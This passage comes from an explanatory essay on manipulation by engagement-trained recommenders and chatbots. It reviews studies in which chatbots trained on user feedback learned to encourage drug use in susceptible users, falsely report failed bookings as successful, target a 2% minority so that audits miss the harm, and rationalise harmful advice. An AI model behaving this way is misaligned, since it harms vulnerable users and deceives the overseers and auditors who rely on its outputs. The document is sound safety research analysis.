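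A constraint sets a limit that no number of clicks can outweigh. Constrained real-time reward, one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared in 2024, requires preferences to develop exactly as they would have if the system had done nothing. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this objective was to do nothing.

An exact constraint can require harm. If "inaction" means the half-partisan random feed, half of the readers who are still broad turn partisan each day. To match this, the news app must show partisan items to half of its remaining broad readers every day, and by day ten only about one reader in 500 would still be broad. The designer could instead require that readers become *no more* partisan than under the random feed. But the designer would then have to decide which direction of change is worse, and the comparison with a baseline was supposed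 to avoid that decision.

An audit tests the finished system before release, without changing how it is trained. Audits are infrequent, so their tests can be slow and expensive. This makes them suitable for criteria that need real people, such as the disclosure test. But an audit gradually turns into training if the company keeps adjusting the system and resubmitting it. If an audit misses a manipulative system one time in ten, and its misses are independent, a company that submits 20 manipulative versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

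### Optimising against a flawed measure

A measure of manipulation can be accurate until a system trains against it. Suppose every partisan item the news app has shown was angry and no balanced item was, so a detector for angry language perfectly separates the two in past logs. The designer deducts one click for each item the detector flags. Ten angry partisan items now score 8.4 − 10 = −1.6, below the 5.0 for balanced items.

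But the catalogue also contains calm partisan articles. Suppose these change readers just as much but get slightly fewer clicks from partisan readers, 0.85 instead of 0.9. Ten of them score 0.3 + 9 × 0.85 = 7.95. The app switches to calm articles, the detector flags nothing, and the reader still turns partisan. Training searches for high reward with a low penalty, so it tends to find the cases where the measure is wrong. Those cases may have been too rare to notice in the old logs.

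The heart reactions to Meta's chatbot show a related problem with real users. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which ones would. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them directly trained to get hearts, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

They then added the prediction to a reward that already included helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). In live tests, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. At the higher weight, the helpfulness score fell by 16% and the chatbot started ending conversations for no reason. Users often give a heart as a friendly way to close a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose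 from 0.72% to 2.8%.

As predicted, these changes produced more hearts, but hearts had become a less reliable measure of conversation quality. Han and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted sum with a constraint, so that hearts count only when a reply already scores highly on helpfulness. A farewell would then earn credit only where it made sense, provided the helpfulness score accurately reflected whether it did.

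*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also from Meta, reports similar trouble with models that predict whether users will continue a chat or give a thumbs-up. Users often give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the model scores long answers above useful questions. Users also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, which rewards flattery. After an unsuccessful experiment, the developers stopped using these predictions as a direct reward and now use them only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

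### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when some users reward a chatbot for harming them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, in four settings:

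- **Therapy:** users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs.
- **Booking:** users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error.
- **Advice:** users were wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time.
- **Politics:** users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

When every user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme opinions, and told people that failed bookings had succeeded. A training horizon of only one or two exchanges did not prevent this.

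Most real users would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to target them when the notes didn't call them gullible.

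An audit can easily miss manipulation that targets susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible, and the chatbot scores 8 out of 10 for harm with them and 0 with everyone else, its average is only 0.16. In the 2% experiment, the trained chatbot did no worse than the original on public tests for flattery and toxic language. An auditor would have to test conversations like those in training and report results for susceptible users separately.

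The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, while the chatbot's results on the public tests improved more.

The second was a filter in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and excluded any that seemed harmful from the good examples the chatbot learned from. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed many harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour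 from the borderline ones that remained.

The study also points to a possible problem with training against intent. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers. A penalty based on stated intentions could therefore miss the behaviour, and might train the system to produce more convincing justifications.

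*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings for 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a different training algorithm and making half of the users susceptible. Some models again learned to exploit the susceptible users. Larger models were less exploitative in therapy (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more exploitative in advice (0.81) and politics (0.72).

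To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to resemble therapy. Telling the models they were therapists alone removed the link between size and exploitation. The relationship between the two came close to that in the therapy setting only after the researchers also stated users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style, which had shown who was seeking approval. Larger models seem better at heeding explicit warnings, but also at detecting subtle signs that someone can be exploited.

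Most of the seven safety benchmarks tested didn't predict which models would become exploitative, though one for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, did in the advice setting. The models' behaviour before training was also a poor guide. Three models of different sizes initially treated the two groups of users alike but differed widely after the feedback training, so an audit has to come after that training.

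The analysis of the rewards is more encouraging. In the therapy and advice settings, replies that asked the user a question received higher rewards, and some models achieved high rewards with little harm. Good behaviour can therefore score highly even under a flawed reward, though training won't necessarily produce it. Both studies used simulated users, so they show what behaviour training can produce, but not how often real people would reward it.

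### Manipulation scores as a training signal

A company could also train a recommender or chatbot against a program that scores manipulation directly. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest candidates, a benchmark with 1,000 scenarios and 15 manipulative strategies, such as false urgency and faked authority. The researchers ran 13 language models through every scenario and had GPT-4o score the resulting 13,000 conversations.

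Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of these conversations. Their scoring habits differed so much that the researchers had to put each person's scores on a common scale before comparing them with GPT-4o's. The correlation was then 0.459, so one set of scores accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. This is some evidence that GPT-4o ranks conversations sensibly, but much weaker evidence for any particular cut-off, which a constraint would need, because rescaling removes differences in how high or low each person scored overall.

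The benchmark's design makes it a poor reward for other reasons too. Each tested model gets a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, so the scores partly reflect how well it follows a manipulative brief. GPT-4o, which assigns the scores, is instructed not to give a zero lightly. The scores correlate at −0.89 with users' resistance to manipulation, but the users are simulated and GPT-4o rates their resistance in the same response as the manipulation. The simulated users are also instructed to have a 30–60% chance of wavering when the model targets a weakness.

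Training against the total score could also discourage good behaviour. When Yue and colleagues told one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to be objective and respect users' autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence fell, but its scores for vagueness and for hiding an agenda behind a neutral manner rose. The researchers think these increases may only reflect more cautious wording. If so, training the model against all 15 strategies would penalise it for that caution.

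PUPPET, the dataset from the chatbot study by Shen and colleagues, has the advantage of measuring real changes in belief. The language models that predicted these changes better than existing detectors were still off by an average of 14 to 17 points on a 100-point scale, while the average change was only about 16 points. Adding people's demographics and personality scores noticeably improved only one of the four models.

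Penalising predicted belief change would be a mistake even if the predictions were perfect, because the penalty would be as large for correcting a user's false belief as for instilling one. Akbulut and colleagues measure the manipulative process and its outcome separately, and a training signal would have to connect the two. For now, these scores seem better suited to selecting conversations for human review than to serving as a reward.

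### Surveys, reactions and endorsement

Platforms already use signals that seem closer to endorsement than clicks do. X's ranking code predicts blocks, mutes and reports as well as likes, and Meta's chatbot collects heart and thumb reactions. A company can also ask a small sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the prediction to the ranking score. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, the tweets people rated highest were less angry than those the engagement ranking chose, which suggests that adding this prediction would change a feed.

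These signals can be less independent of engagement than they look. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. If a new user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. A company that chooses its measure of satisfaction this way will tend to discard measures that show high satisfaction among users who later leave.

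Even an honest survey about individual posts wouldn't protect the news reader, because the answers reflect the reader's taste at the time. Suppose readers call an item worthwhile as often as they click on it. Ten partisan items then get 8.4 favourable answers on average and ten balanced ones get 5.0, because nine of the ten partisan items go to someone who already has partisan taste. Blocks and mutes have the same weakness, since a converted reader may mute the balanced sources.

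Endorsement of a change requires a question about the change, asked before it begins. A designer could use the answer to decide how much of the incentive to remove:

score = clicks with taste held fixed + c × extra clicks from the change in taste

Here c is 1 if the user said yes at sign-up and 0 if they said no. For the news reader, c is 0, so partisan items score 3.0 and balanced items score 5.0. For the listener, c is 1, so jazz scores 3.0 + 5.4 = 8.4 and pop scores 5.0. The news app now ranks balanced items above partisan ones, while the music app ranks jazz above pop.

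Choosing c for everyone else is difficult. Users who answer "not sure" or don't answer need a value close to 0. If c were one half for the unsure users, partisan items would score 3.0 + 2.7 = 5.7 and the app would convert all of those users. The same happens at any value above about 0.37.

The designer also has to fix c before training and prevent the system from changing it, or the app could gain by influencing the listener's answer. Each kind of change needs its own c. If a single c covered the whole person, a yes to jazz would also give the app credit for getting the listener to spend more hours on the app.
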